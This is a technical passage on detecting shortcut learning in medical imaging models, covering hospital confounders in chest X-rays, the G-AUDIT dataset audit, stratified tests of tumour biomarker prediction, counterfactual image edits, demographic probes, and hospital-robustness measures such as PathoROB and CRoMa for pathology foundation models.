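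A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. (Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 95% interval was wide, from 0.745 to 0.885.) When the researchers tested the network within each hospital separately, its AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. A second network, trained to recognise the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images.

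Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut while keeping the overall rate of pneumonia constant. When pneumonia was equally common in the images from both hospitals, a network trained on them did about as well in Indiana as on its own test data. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, performance improved on the pooled test data but not in Indiana.

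They also put all of a patient's images in either the training data or the test data. The 112,120 NIH images came from 30,805 patients, so splitting image by image would have tested the network on many patients whose other images it was trained on, which is another form of leakage.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported systems that accurately detected the infection on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that such systems relied on confounders and failed in new hospitals. They blamed the way developers had assembled the training data, which created nearly ideal conditions for learning shortcuts. They also warned that testing on outside data is not enough to rule out a shortcut, because the same confounder may be present there.

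Later work traced some shortcuts to particular datasets. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether classifiers that each respond to one image property could separate COVID-19 images from the rest. The sharpness and contrast classifiers could do so in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

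A list of possible confounders should include hospital, ward, scanner, image size, year and marks on the image. Treatment is another, because a chest drain on an X-ray shows that a doctor has already diagnosed the collapsed lung that the model is supposed to find. The list should also include missing measurements, and other diseases or mutations that tend to occur with the target.

### Ranking possible shortcuts with G-AUDIT

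*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) proposes G-AUDIT, a procedure that can help prioritize a long list of possible confounders. It ranks a dataset's recorded attributes by utility, which is how much an attribute reveals about the outcome, and detectability, which is how well a network can infer the attribute from the input. A confounder needs both to become a shortcut. For example, an image model cannot use the scanner to predict illness if the scanner leaves no trace in the image, and it gains nothing from identifying the scanner if the scanner is unrelated to illness.

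Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the outcome:

utility = H(outcome) − H(outcome | attribute)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the second term is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. G-AUDIT also adjusts the result for chance agreement and the number of categories.

In hospital 1 from the previous section, half the patients were ill, so the uncertainty was 1 bit per patient. Of the patients X-rayed with the portable scanner, 80% were ill, compared with 20% of the others. Knowing which scanner was used reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, which gives a utility of 0.28 before any adjustment. In hospital 2, where illness was unrelated to the scanner, the utility is 0.

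Detectability takes more work:

1. Divide the dataset into several parts.
2. Hold out one part and train a network on the others to predict the attribute from the input, for example the year from a skin photograph.
3. Use the network to predict the attribute for the part held out.
4. Repeat until every record has a prediction from a network that did not train on it.
5. Compute the mutual information between the predicted and the true attribute.

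The disease itself can affect the input, as a tumour affects a photograph. If most of the malignant lesions in a dataset came from one year, a network could predict the year by recognising malignancy. G-AUDIT prevents this by training a separate network for each outcome, one on malignant lesions and one on benign lesions.

It omits this step when the input is a cause of the outcome, as when intensive-care measurements are used to predict death, because looking only at patients who died could create an association that does not exist in the whole population. For example, suppose injury and infection are unrelated but either can be fatal. Among patients who died, those without an injury are more likely to have had an infection.

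Drenkow and colleagues applied the procedure to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with malignancy as the outcome:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Anatomical location | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

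The year and the two image dimensions rank first because they are high on both measures. None of them describes the patient, and they probably indicate which camera or clinic the image came from. The networks could detect them even though the researchers had resized every image to the same size. Age was also associated with malignancy, but the networks could barely infer it from the photographs.

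If a marker has two values and the outcome splits the patients evenly, a utility of 0.05 means that the marker agrees with the outcome about 63% of the time. To estimate how much such a weak association could harm a model, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial, fully visible marker to the images and varied how closely it followed the outcome. They trained a model at each level and tested it on images where the marker always indicated the wrong answer. At utilities as low as those found in the skin data, AUROC dropped by about 0.2.

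That is roughly a worst case, since few hospitals would completely reverse an association and real attributes are less visible than the artificial marker. The experiment is still useful because utility values are not comparable between datasets, so no fixed value can be used as a warning threshold.

G-AUDIT also works on text and tables. The researchers applied it to the task of recognising stigmatising language about patients in 5,201 extracts from medical records. In two of the three versions of the task, clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently, because all of the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

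In data on 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes indicated that a value was missing, such as a temperature reading. More detectable attributes also tended to be easier for a simple classifier to read from the representation of a model trained to predict death. The rank correlation between detectability and the classifier's performance ranged from 0.75 to 0.92 across six types of detection model.

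*Data AUDIT* (2023) tested an earlier version of the method more directly. It used hundreds of trained models and found that the screening reliably identified artefacts almost invisible to people.

An attribute can rank high without being a shortcut. In hospital 1 the lung sign has the same utility as the scanner, and a good network could detect both. Drenkow and colleagues therefore leave clinical experts to decide which attributes are legitimate evidence. G-AUDIT also ranks only recorded attributes, and it does not examine the model that a hospital will use.

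### Testing the model within strata

Computing AUROC separately for each scanner would have exposed the shortcut in hospital 1. This is an example of stratified evaluation, which works for any recorded confounder that divides patients into groups, or strata.

Tumour biomarkers are a good test case for shortcuts because many of them occur together. In *Assessing genotype−phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues trained a model to predict microsatellite instability (MSI) and mutations in the BRAF gene from tissue slides. MSI is an accumulation of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA. About a quarter of the colorectal tumours in the study had MSI, and tumours with MSI are much more likely than others to have a BRAF mutation. On 645 patients from cohorts the model had not seen, its mean AUROC for BRAF was 0.78.

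Compare that with a rule that ignores the slide and predicts a BRAF mutation whenever the tumour has MSI. From the study's patient counts:

| Stratum | BRAF mutated | BRAF not mutated | AUROC of the MSI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 135 | 510 | 0.78 |
| With MSI | 96 | 81 | 0.50 |
| Without MSI | 39 | 429 | 0.50 |

The rule matches the model's AUROC using only BRAF's association with MSI. This is possible because 64% of the pairs that make up the overall AUROC compare a patient with MSI to one without it. Within either group, the rule is no better than guessing.

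The model retained some predictive ability within strata. Among patients without MSI, Gustav and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.70. They describe this discrimination as minimal, though they think the model had picked up subtle patterns specific to the mutations. Removing MSI from the training targets hardly changed the AUROC for BRAF, which fell from 0.77 to 0.76 in one cohort and from 0.83 to 0.82 in another. The tissue changes associated with MSI are still visible on the slides even when the model isn't trained to predict MSI.

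Muhammad Dawood and colleagues tested the same weakness on a larger scale in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026). Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* for the paper describes an analysis of 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. The researchers first identified biomarkers that occurred together more or less often than chance would explain. They then grouped the patients by these biomarkers, tumour grade (how abnormal the cells look) and the number of mutations in the tumour.

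When Dawood and colleagues stratified by BRAF status, the AUROC for MSI fell substantially, as did the AUROC for BRAF when they stratified by MSI status. MSI predicts a response to immunotherapy, while the common BRAF mutation V600E is a target for BRAF inhibitors in combination with other drugs. A model that confuses the two biomarkers could therefore point towards the wrong treatment despite a high overall AUROC.

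Grade had a similar effect. The table below shows AUROCs for mutations in the TP53 gene in endometrial cancer. Both models used the representations of TITAN, a foundation model for tissue slides, and the researchers trained them on the TCGA collection and tested them again on a separate collection, CPTAC:

| Collection | Model | All tumours | High-grade tumours only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA | Predicts one biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 |
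| TCGA | Predicts several together | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| CPTAC | Predicts one biomarker | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| CPTAC | Predicts several together | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Another TP53 model had an AUROC of 0.70 for high-grade tumours in TCGA but 0.36, worse than chance, for those in CPTAC. Dawood and colleagues attribute the reversal to TP53 mutations being more common in high-grade tumours than in others in TCGA, but less common in CPTAC. That can only be part of the explanation, because every tumour in this comparison was high-grade.

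They also trained separate models within each grade of breast cancer, and the AUROC for TP53 fell from 0.84 for all grades together to about 0.73. Each of these models was trained on fewer patients, which would lower its AUROC even without a confounder. Differences in race do not explain the pattern, because the researchers found similar drops when they repeated the analysis on 717 White patients. In that group, the AUROC for the oestrogen receptor, which guides hormone treatment, was 0.85 overall and 0.66 among grade 1 tumours.

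A model should also beat a prediction made from the confounder alone. University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, a press release about the study, says the AI systems were just over 80% accurate on certain tasks, compared with about 75% for tumour grade alone. Pathologists already record the grade, so the AI would add about five percentage points.

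Stratified results can be imprecise because each stratum contains fewer patients. The stratum without MSI contained only 39 patients with a BRAF mutation, so an AUROC of 0.65 there would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.75. Van Calster and colleagues' minimum of 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group applies to each stratum separately, and many datasets are too small to meet it.

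A permutation test, which Dawood and colleagues also used, can check whether a drop is larger than chance would produce. In a simple version, the evaluator shuffles the stratum labels among patients many times and counts how often the shuffled groups show a drop at least as large as the real one.

Automated shortcut detectors need a similar check. Several methods in *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit that looks for shortcuts in embeddings, reported a shortcut every time on data that had none. *SHORTKIT-ML* recommends using these methods only in combination with others.

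A model may be detecting a mutation's biological effects even if its performance reliably drops when only tumours of the same grade are compared. If the mutation makes a tumour grow more abnormally, grade is partly an effect of the mutation, so comparing within a grade removes some of the genuine signal. The drop does show how little the model adds for a doctor who already knows the grade.

### Changing only the suspected cue

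A counterfactual edit tests a cue more directly. The evaluator changes the cue in a patient's input, keeps everything else the same and compares the model's predictions before and after the change. Some edits are easy, such as deleting "home tomorrow" from a note or covering the letter that marks the left side of an X-ray. If the predicted risk changes consistently across many patients, the model is using the cue.

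Other cues affect the whole image. A portable X-ray usually passes through the patient from front to back and a standard one from back to front, which changes the apparent size of the heart. Covering a corner of the image can't remove this cue, so researchers use generative models to edit the whole image.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, introduced one called RadCF. It takes an X-ray together with the view, the patient's age and sex, and whether there is fluid around the lungs. It then works in three steps:

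1. Infer a code for everything in the image that those four attributes do not explain, such as the shape of the patient's ribs.
2. Change one attribute, for example the view.
3. Generate a new image from the same code and the changed attribute.

The edit is informative only if it changes the chosen attribute and nothing else. Xing and colleagues check this by regenerating the image with no attribute changed, which should reproduce the original, and by making an edit and then reversing it. They also run separate classifiers on the edited images to see whether only that attribute changed.

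After RadCF switched the view, the classifiers recognised the new view in 99.6% of images and the patient's original sex in 94.8%. They recognised the original fluid status in only 72.6%, compared with 76.2% for the best competing method. Some of these failures may be classifier errors. But if the edit sometimes adds or removes fluid, an evaluator could attribute a change in risk to the view when the fluid caused it.

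Regenerating an X-ray without changing it is a useful control because it shows how much the generator itself affects the model's prediction. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.62 for the original X-ray, 0.57 for the unchanged regeneration and 0.35 for the version with a different view. Regeneration alone lowers the risk by 0.05, so the change of view accounts for about 0.22 of the total drop of 0.27. According to Xing and colleagues, RadCF's images can reveal a shortcut in a classifier and help to reduce it.

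Researchers also use counterfactual images without choosing a cue in advance. They search for a change to an image that would reverse the model's prediction, then examine what changed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) advises that the counterfactual image should still look real and ideally differ from the original in a single concept. If that difference has no causal connection to the outcome, the model may have learned a shortcut. This search can reveal cues that nobody thought to list.

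Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, argue that using a generative model to explain a classifier adds a second black box, which makes it hard to separate the classifier's behaviour from the generator's. They instead build their images from evidence extracted from the classifier itself and report that these stay closer to the originals. Their method looks for changes that reverse a prediction, so it does not replace a controlled edit of a chosen cue, such as the imaging view.

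### When a correlated cue is legitimate evidence

Some confounders carry real information. MSI makes a BRAF mutation more likely, and a patient who needs a portable X-ray is more likely to be seriously ill. A doctor would take both facts into account, so criticising a model for doing the same can seem unreasonable. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that some of the words they masked may reflect legitimate clinical planning.

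Whether reliance on a cue is harmful depends largely on the decision the model is used for. A manager who wants to know how many beds will be free tomorrow can use a model that picks up "home tomorrow" from the notes, because the surgeon's plan is available in time and predicts discharge well. A surgeon who wants to know whether a patient is ready to leave would only get the same plan back as a risk score, and might mistake it for a second opinion.

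In the BRAF example, too, a laboratory that could sequence only some tumours would find 96 of the 135 mutations (71%) by testing the 177 tumours with MSI, which might be an acceptable way to set priorities. But if doctors used MSI to choose drugs, they would wrongly assume a BRAF mutation in 81 patients who have MSI, and miss the mutation in 39 who don't. Dawood and colleagues accordingly see a role for slide-based models in screening, but not as a replacement for the molecular test that confirms the result.

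The association also has to hold wherever the hospital uses the model. Associations that depend on how a hospital organises its work are fragile. If a hospital buys more portable scanners, for example, the link between portable scanning and illness could weaken within weeks. Biological associations are often more stable, but the TP53 results show that the link between a mutation and tumour grade can differ between two datasets of the same cancer.

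A stable cue can still be unacceptable if it reflects unequal treatment. In the study of stigmatising language, Drenkow and colleagues argue that a model should not use a patient's demographics as a shortcut, even when those demographics predict the label, because the aim was an unbiased measure of how common such language is.

If a cue is legitimate, developers can add it as a separate input instead of relying on an image model to detect it. Staff can then see how much the cue contributes to a prediction and recalibrate the model if the cue's association with the outcome changes. The image model may still detect the cue in the image, so the evaluator should repeat the stratified test on the combined model.

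## Measuring what a representation encodes

Stratified tests and edited images show whether a finished model's predictions depend on a suspected cue. An evaluator can also measure what the representation encodes about the patient, the scanner or the hospital. This requires only the encoder and some labelled images, so a team can do it before building the final classifier. A probe tests whether a simple classifier can recover a fact from the representation. Geometric measures test which facts dominate the representation, for example whether a tissue sample lies closer to samples of the same disease or to samples from the same hospital.

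### How to run a probe

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chest X-ray encoder records the patient's sex. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the encoder and compute the representation of every image.
2. Divide the patients, rather than the images, into a training group and a test group.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts sex from the representations of the training patients. A nearest-neighbour classifier is the usual alternative. It gives each test image the most common label among the k training images with the most similar representations.
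4. Compute AUROC or balanced accuracy on the test patients. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers in each class, averaged over the classes, so guessing between two classes scores 0.5 even if one is much larger.
5. Repeat the procedure with control labels and simple baselines.

Splitting the data by patient prevents leakage between the training and test sets, as it did in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study. The public CheXpert dataset has about three chest X-rays per patient, so without this split a probe could score well just by recognising patients.

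Random control labels can expose a faulty split. The evaluator assigns each patient a random "sex", applies it to all of that patient's images and retrains the probe. With a proper split, the score should drop to about 0.5. If it stays clearly higher, some patients are probably on both sides of the split.

Baselines are necessary because some facts are easy to recover from almost any transformation of an image. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) ran their probes on disease models, a network with random weights, and a network trained only on everyday photographs. If a probe scores no higher on a disease model than on the other two networks, the disease model's medical training doesn't explain why the fact can be recovered. Another useful baseline predicts the fact without the image, from ordinary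 data such as age and diagnosis.

The type of probe also affects the result. A logistic regression can detect a fact that has only a small influence on the representation as a whole. A nearest-neighbour probe relies on overall similarity, so it works well only if the fact helps determine which images lie close together. A low score on either probe does not prove that the information is absent, since a more complicated classifier might detect it.

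### Readable does not mean used

Race is the best-known example of a patient attribute that networks can unexpectedly predict from medical images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White), a task radiologists generally regard as impossible. AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from datasets not used in training.

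Simple baselines scored far below that result. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, the diagnoses at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and build combined 0.65. The signal was also hard to remove. AUROC stayed above 0.95 on images reduced to 160 by 160 pixels, and in most cases one ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. One control, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases, did score considerably lower, at 0.75.

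These networks were trained to predict race, so their scores reflect the information about race in the images. Gichoya and colleagues also froze a network trained to detect disease, trained a new final layer on its representation, and found that this layer could predict race. They concluded that disease models risk relying on race in their predictions.

Glocker and colleagues object that such a probe cannot show whether the disease model uses the information. A small example illustrates why. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and four kinds of patient:

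| Patient | z₁ | z₂ | Disease score, z₁ + z₂ | Sex probe, z₁ − z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill woman | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ill man | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Healthy woman | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Healthy man | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The probe identifies every patient's sex, but sex has no effect on the disease score. Suppose the disease classifier computes 1.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ instead. Ill women score 3 and ill men score 1, so a cut-off of 2 would miss every ill man. The probe would still identify every patient's sex, because the representation has not changed.

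Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity. A negative result is reassuring if the disease classifier is as simple as the probe, because the classifier could not have used information that the probe could not find. A positive result means only that the evaluator has to investigate further.

Evaluators can check whether differences between groups in the test data could explain a difference in errors. Glocker and colleagues set a single threshold at which the overall false positive rate for the label "no finding" was 20%, meaning that the model called 20% of patients with an abnormality healthy. The rate among Black patients was 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR, another public collection. After they resampled the test data so that the racial groups matched in size, age and disease prevalence, these rates fell to 20% and 21%.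 Most of the gap therefore came from the make-up of the test data.

After resampling, the CheXpert model still detected a smaller share of cases of fluid around the lungs among Black patients (72%) than among White patients (78%).

A second approach is to train one network to predict disease, race and sex together. If race or sex helped to identify disease, adding those labels should improve disease detection. When Glocker and colleagues did this, AUROC stayed within 0.02 of the original model's in every subgroup they tested.

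However, the joint training affected errors at the chosen threshold. In MIMIC-CXR, the share of fluid cases detected rose from 84% to 86% among White patients and fell from 79% to 74% among Black patients. A network that encodes race more strongly may therefore assign different risks to different groups without a change in AUROC, although comparing two trained networks provides only limited evidence.

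Later studies tested more systematically whether encoding is linked to errors. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* correlates how strongly a model encodes an attribute with how unevenly it performs across groups. This requires several versions of the model that encode the attribute to different degrees. If the versions that encode it more strongly also perform more unevenly, the attribute is more likely to be influencing predictions.

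*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* probed frozen disease models for chest X-rays, eye images and skin images. It found substantial information about age, race and sex in all three types of model, along with unequal performance between groups. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) compared how demographic groups were distributed within a chest X-ray foundation model's representation, then related the differences to errors in disease detection.

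Editing the suspected attribute in an image gives more direct evidence that the model uses it, if the edit changes nothing else. Sparse features, which split a representation into smaller parts, can help locate the information about that attribute.

### From probes to neighbourhoods

If both the disease and the hospital can be read from the representation, the evaluator needs to know which influences it more. One way to find out is to treat each representation as a point and look at its nearest neighbours. Nearness is usually measured by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. It is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and increases as the angle between them grows.

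Most of this work uses tissue slides, and many public slide collections record which hospital each slide came from. Researchers divide each slide into small images called tiles and compute a representation for each tile.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* introduced the Robustness Index in 2025. Its authors, de Jong and colleagues, took the 50 nearest neighbours of every tile and computed:

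original index = neighbours of the same cancer type / neighbours from the same hospital

Both counts are totals over all tiles. A value above 1 means that neighbours share a cancer type more often than they share a hospital. The test used 2,000 tiles from five cancer types and five hospitals. Of the ten encoders, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI scored 0.88 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest neighbours that led to a wrong classification came from the same hospital as the misclassified tile, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

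A later benchmark called PathoROB uses the same name for a different formula. It counts only neighbours that match the tile in one respect:

PathoROB index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours that have the same tissue class as a tile but come from another hospital, and OS is the number that have another tissue class but come from the same hospital. Both are summed over all tiles. The benchmark excludes neighbours from the same slide because they would be similar for trivial reasons.

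For example, a tile, called the anchor, might have 11 nearest neighbours. Eight share both its tissue class and its hospital, one shares only the class and two share only the hospital. The anchor adds 1 to SO and 2 to OS, so on its own it would give an index of 1/3. The original formula would give (8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.90. That ratio is closer to 1 because it includes the eight neighbours that match on both, even though we cannot tell whether they are close because of tissue or hospital.

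The two versions also have different scales:

| | Original index | PathoROB index |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0 upwards, no maximum | 0 to 1 |
| Tissue and hospital equally influential | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value for the example anchor | 0.90 | 0.33 |

A published value of 0.9 would therefore mean that the hospital slightly dominates on the original scale, but that tissue strongly dominates on the PathoROB scale. Evaluators should check which formula each developer used before comparing encoders.

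The PathoROB benchmark covers about 100,000 tiles, 28 tissue classes and 34 hospitals, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped develop it. Probes identified the hospital a tile came from with 88 to 98% accuracy across 20 foundation models, all of which had robustness deficits. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because it had associated the tile's hospital with healthy tissue.

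### CRoMa, a margin for every tile

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found three faults in the PathoROB index:

- It counts neighbours without regard to distance. A neighbour almost identical to the anchor counts as much as one at the edge of the neighbourhood.
- It produces one number for the whole dataset, so an evaluator cannot see which tiles the hospital dominates.
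- It leaves out any anchor whose neighbours all match it in both respects or in neither. Different encoders therefore receive scores based on different tiles.

The index left out most anchors on Camelyon, a set of 20,400 tiles of normal and cancerous lymph-node tissue from two hospitals. Only 10 to 46% of tiles counted, depending on the encoder. PathoROB chooses the number of neighbours that best predicts the tissue class, which was 11 on Camelyon. In groups this small, 86 to 93% of neighbours shared both class and hospital with the anchor, and the first informative neighbour typically ranked about 149th.

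Ignoring how far away each neighbour is mattered less. When Grisi and colleagues weighted neighbours by distance without changing the rest of the index, no encoder's score on Camelyon moved by more than 0.07, and the ranking of encoders hardly changed.

Their replacement, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), searches as far as necessary to find informative neighbours. For each anchor, it takes the five nearest tiles of the same class from another hospital and averages their cosine distances, giving d_SO. It does the same for the five nearest tiles of another class from the same hospital, giving d_OS. Then:

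CRoMa = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

Suppose tiles of the same class from another hospital lie at distances of 0.26, 0.28, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34 from a given tile, so d_SO is 0.30. Tiles of another class from the same hospital lie at 0.16, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24, so d_OS is 0.20. The margin is (0.20 − 0.30) / (0.20 + 0.30) = −0.20. It is negative because the tile is closer, on average, to tiles that share its hospital but not its class than to tiles that share its class but not its hospital. If the two averages were swapped, the margin would be +0.20, and the tile would be closer to those that share its class.

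Doubling every distance leaves the margin unchanged, so the margin can be compared across encoders even if one spreads its points much more widely than another. This matters in practice because typical distances in four whole-slide encoders differed by a factor of up to 80.

Grisi and colleagues computed the margin for 20 encoders on Camelyon. The table gives eight of them, with balanced accuracies from nearest-neighbour probes:

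| Encoder | Tissue accuracy | Hospital accuracy | PathoROB index | Tiles counted by the index | Median margin | Tiles with margin of 0 or less | Mean margin of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.806 | 31% | 0.20 | 13% | −0.11 |
| CONCH | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.662 | 36% | 0.20 | 23% | −0.20 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.983 | 0.927 | 0.842 | 38% | 0.19 | 9% | −0.07 |
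| Midnight-12k | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.478 | 20% | 0.11 | 35% | −0.35 |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.986 | 0.978 | 0.664 | 17% | 0.08 | 22% | −0.14 |
| UNI | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.108 | 10% | −0.03 | 65% | −0.22 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.954 | 0.999 | 0.019 | 17% | −0.21 | 93% | −0.50 |
| Hibou-L | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.013 | 12% | −0.44 | 99% | −0.66 |

Across all 20, the hospital could be predicted with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00. Median margins ranged from −0.44 to 0.20, and 13 were positive. At a margin of 0.20, tiles of the wrong class from the same hospital are about 1.5 times as far away as tiles of the right class from the other hospital. At −0.44, the tiles of the right class are farther away, by a factor of about 2.6.

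CONCH and Hibou-L recognise tissue equally well but are at opposite ends of the range for how strongly the hospital shapes their representations. High tissue accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of the hospital's influence. Even the best encoders had tiles that the hospital dominated, and in every encoder the worst tenth of tiles had a negative average margin.

A good margin does not make an encoder useful. DINOv2-B, which learned only from everyday photographs, had a median margin of 0.05, higher than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders, but it was worse than all 20 at recognising tumour tissue.

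The results were similar on two other tile collections, one with four cancer types from four hospitals and one with oesophageal tissue. Rank correlations between the collections, based on the order of the encoders, were about 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. Most medians were higher than on Camelyon, but the worst tenth was still negative for every encoder. The main exception to the stable ranking was Midnight-12k, which ranked seventh on Camelyon and first on the other two. It was pretrained on the archive that supplied the four cancer types, which may have inflated its lead on that collection.

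### What the margin adds to a plain probe

On Camelyon, the median margin had a rank correlation of −0.94 with the accuracy of the hospital probe, so the simpler probe alone would have ranked the 20 encoders in almost the same order. The PathoROB index had a correlation of −0.95 with the same probe, so neither measure adds much to a ranking on this dataset.

The correlation is weaker in the other two collections, at about −0.75 for the four cancer types and −0.86 for oesophageal tissue, based on the values that Grisi and colleagues list.

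When the probe's accuracy is close to its maximum, the margin is more informative. The probe identified the hospital with an accuracy of 0.999 from both UNI and another encoder, Prost40M, but their median margins were −0.03 and −0.32. Each tile also has its own margin, so an evaluator can find the tiles where an encoder does worst. Midnight-12k and H-optimus-1 had nearly equal hospital accuracies and similar medians, but the average margin in the worst tenth of tiles was −0.35 for Midnight-12k and −0.14 for H-optimus-1. An evaluator could check whether those tiles share a tumour subtype or patient group. Grisi and colleagues suggest this use but have not yet demonstrated it.

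They tested whether the margin predicts damage to classifiers built on the encoder. They trained logistic regressions to recognise tissue while gradually increasing the association between tissue and hospital, from none to the point where each tissue class in the training data came from different hospitals. The number of tiles and the overall shares of each class and hospital stayed the same. The test data remained balanced, so a classifier that relied on the hospital would lose accuracy.

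The researchers measured the loss as a share of the accuracy above chance:

loss = (original accuracy − new accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance)

With two classes, a drop from 0.95 to 0.792 is a loss of 35%, while a drop from 0.60 to 0.50 is a loss of 100%. Without the correction for chance, both would be losses of about 17%. The final score averages the loss over all strengths of the association.

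Encoders with higher median margins lost less performance. The rank correlation between the margin and retained performance was 0.88 on Camelyon and 0.93 on each of the other collections. It ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 on hospitals absent from the training data, where unfamiliar images also affect accuracy. The PathoROB index predicted the losses about as well, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 on hospitals in the training data. Grisi and colleagues do not report how well the plain hospital probe would have predicted the losses, so it is unclear whether the margin predicts them better.

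The relationship was less consistent across four whole-slide encoders tested on 1,000 prostate biopsies. PRISM had a median margin of 0.26 and lost 7.8% of its above-chance accuracy on familiar hospitals. MOOZY had a median margin of −0.02 but lost slightly less, 6.5%. TITAN and Prov-GigaPath had much lower margins and lost 18.9% and 24.5%.

The margin also depends on how many possible neighbours of each kind the test data contains. In a version of the biopsy data with six tumour grades, each slide had 250 possible neighbours of the same grade from the other hospital, but 1,250 of a different grade from its own hospital. The larger group is likely to contain closer neighbours by chance, which would lower the margin. Grisi and colleagues avoided this by comparing two grades at a time. They also note that the method needs a label for the confounder, and that "hospital" combines differences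 in scanner, stain and tissue preparation.

Evaluators without tissue labels can use a silhouette score, which measures how tightly slides cluster by hospital. In *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025) averaged each slide's tile representations, reduced the result to two dimensions and computed the score by hospital. A value near 0 means the hospitals overlap, and a value near 1 means they form separate clusters.

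Eight encoders scored between 0.03 and 0.69 on 621 skin-tumour slides from two Spanish hospitals. The scores correlated strongly with the original Robustness Index (absolute correlation 0.89). Differences in the silhouette score accounted for 35 to 43% of the variation in classification accuracy between encoders, depending on the type of classifier.

Without tissue labels, a difference between patients can look like a difference between scanners. One type of benign tumour made up 38% of the slides from Valencia and 26% of those from Granada, so some of the separation between the hospitals could come from the tumours rather than the scanners.

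### Making encoders more robust by fine-tuning

If an encoder has a poor margin, a team can choose another encoder, correct the representations afterwards or retrain the encoder. According to BIFOLD, correcting the representations can substantially reduce hospital-driven errors but does not eliminate them.

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, tested further training. The researchers, most of whom work at the company Waiv, fine-tuned ten pathology encoders to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. Making an encoder ignore such differences could also erase useful biological detail, so they compared each encoder's performance before and after on three sets of tasks:

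| Measure | Mean before | Mean after | Encoders that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathoROB index | 0.72 | 0.87 | 10 of 10 |
| Correlation between predicted and measured gene expression | 0.398 | 0.411 | 9 of 10 |
| Average score on 63 slide-level tasks | 54.9 | 56.6 | 10 of 10 |
| Sum of ranks on six tile-level tasks (lower is better) | 62 | 49 | 8 of 10 |

On average, the encoders became more robust and slightly more accurate. The paper's headline 43% gain in performance is a gain in the encoders' ranks relative to each other, which can change a lot when the underlying scores are close.

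Some results also got worse after fine-tuning. H0-mini's rank sum on the tile-level tasks rose from 61 to 65 (lower is better), and GenBio-PathFM's correlation with gene expression fell by 0.002. Even UNI2-h, the best encoder overall after fine-tuning, fell from 86.3 to 85.5 with a linear classifier. A team that needs an encoder for one task should therefore test it on that task before and after fine-tuning.

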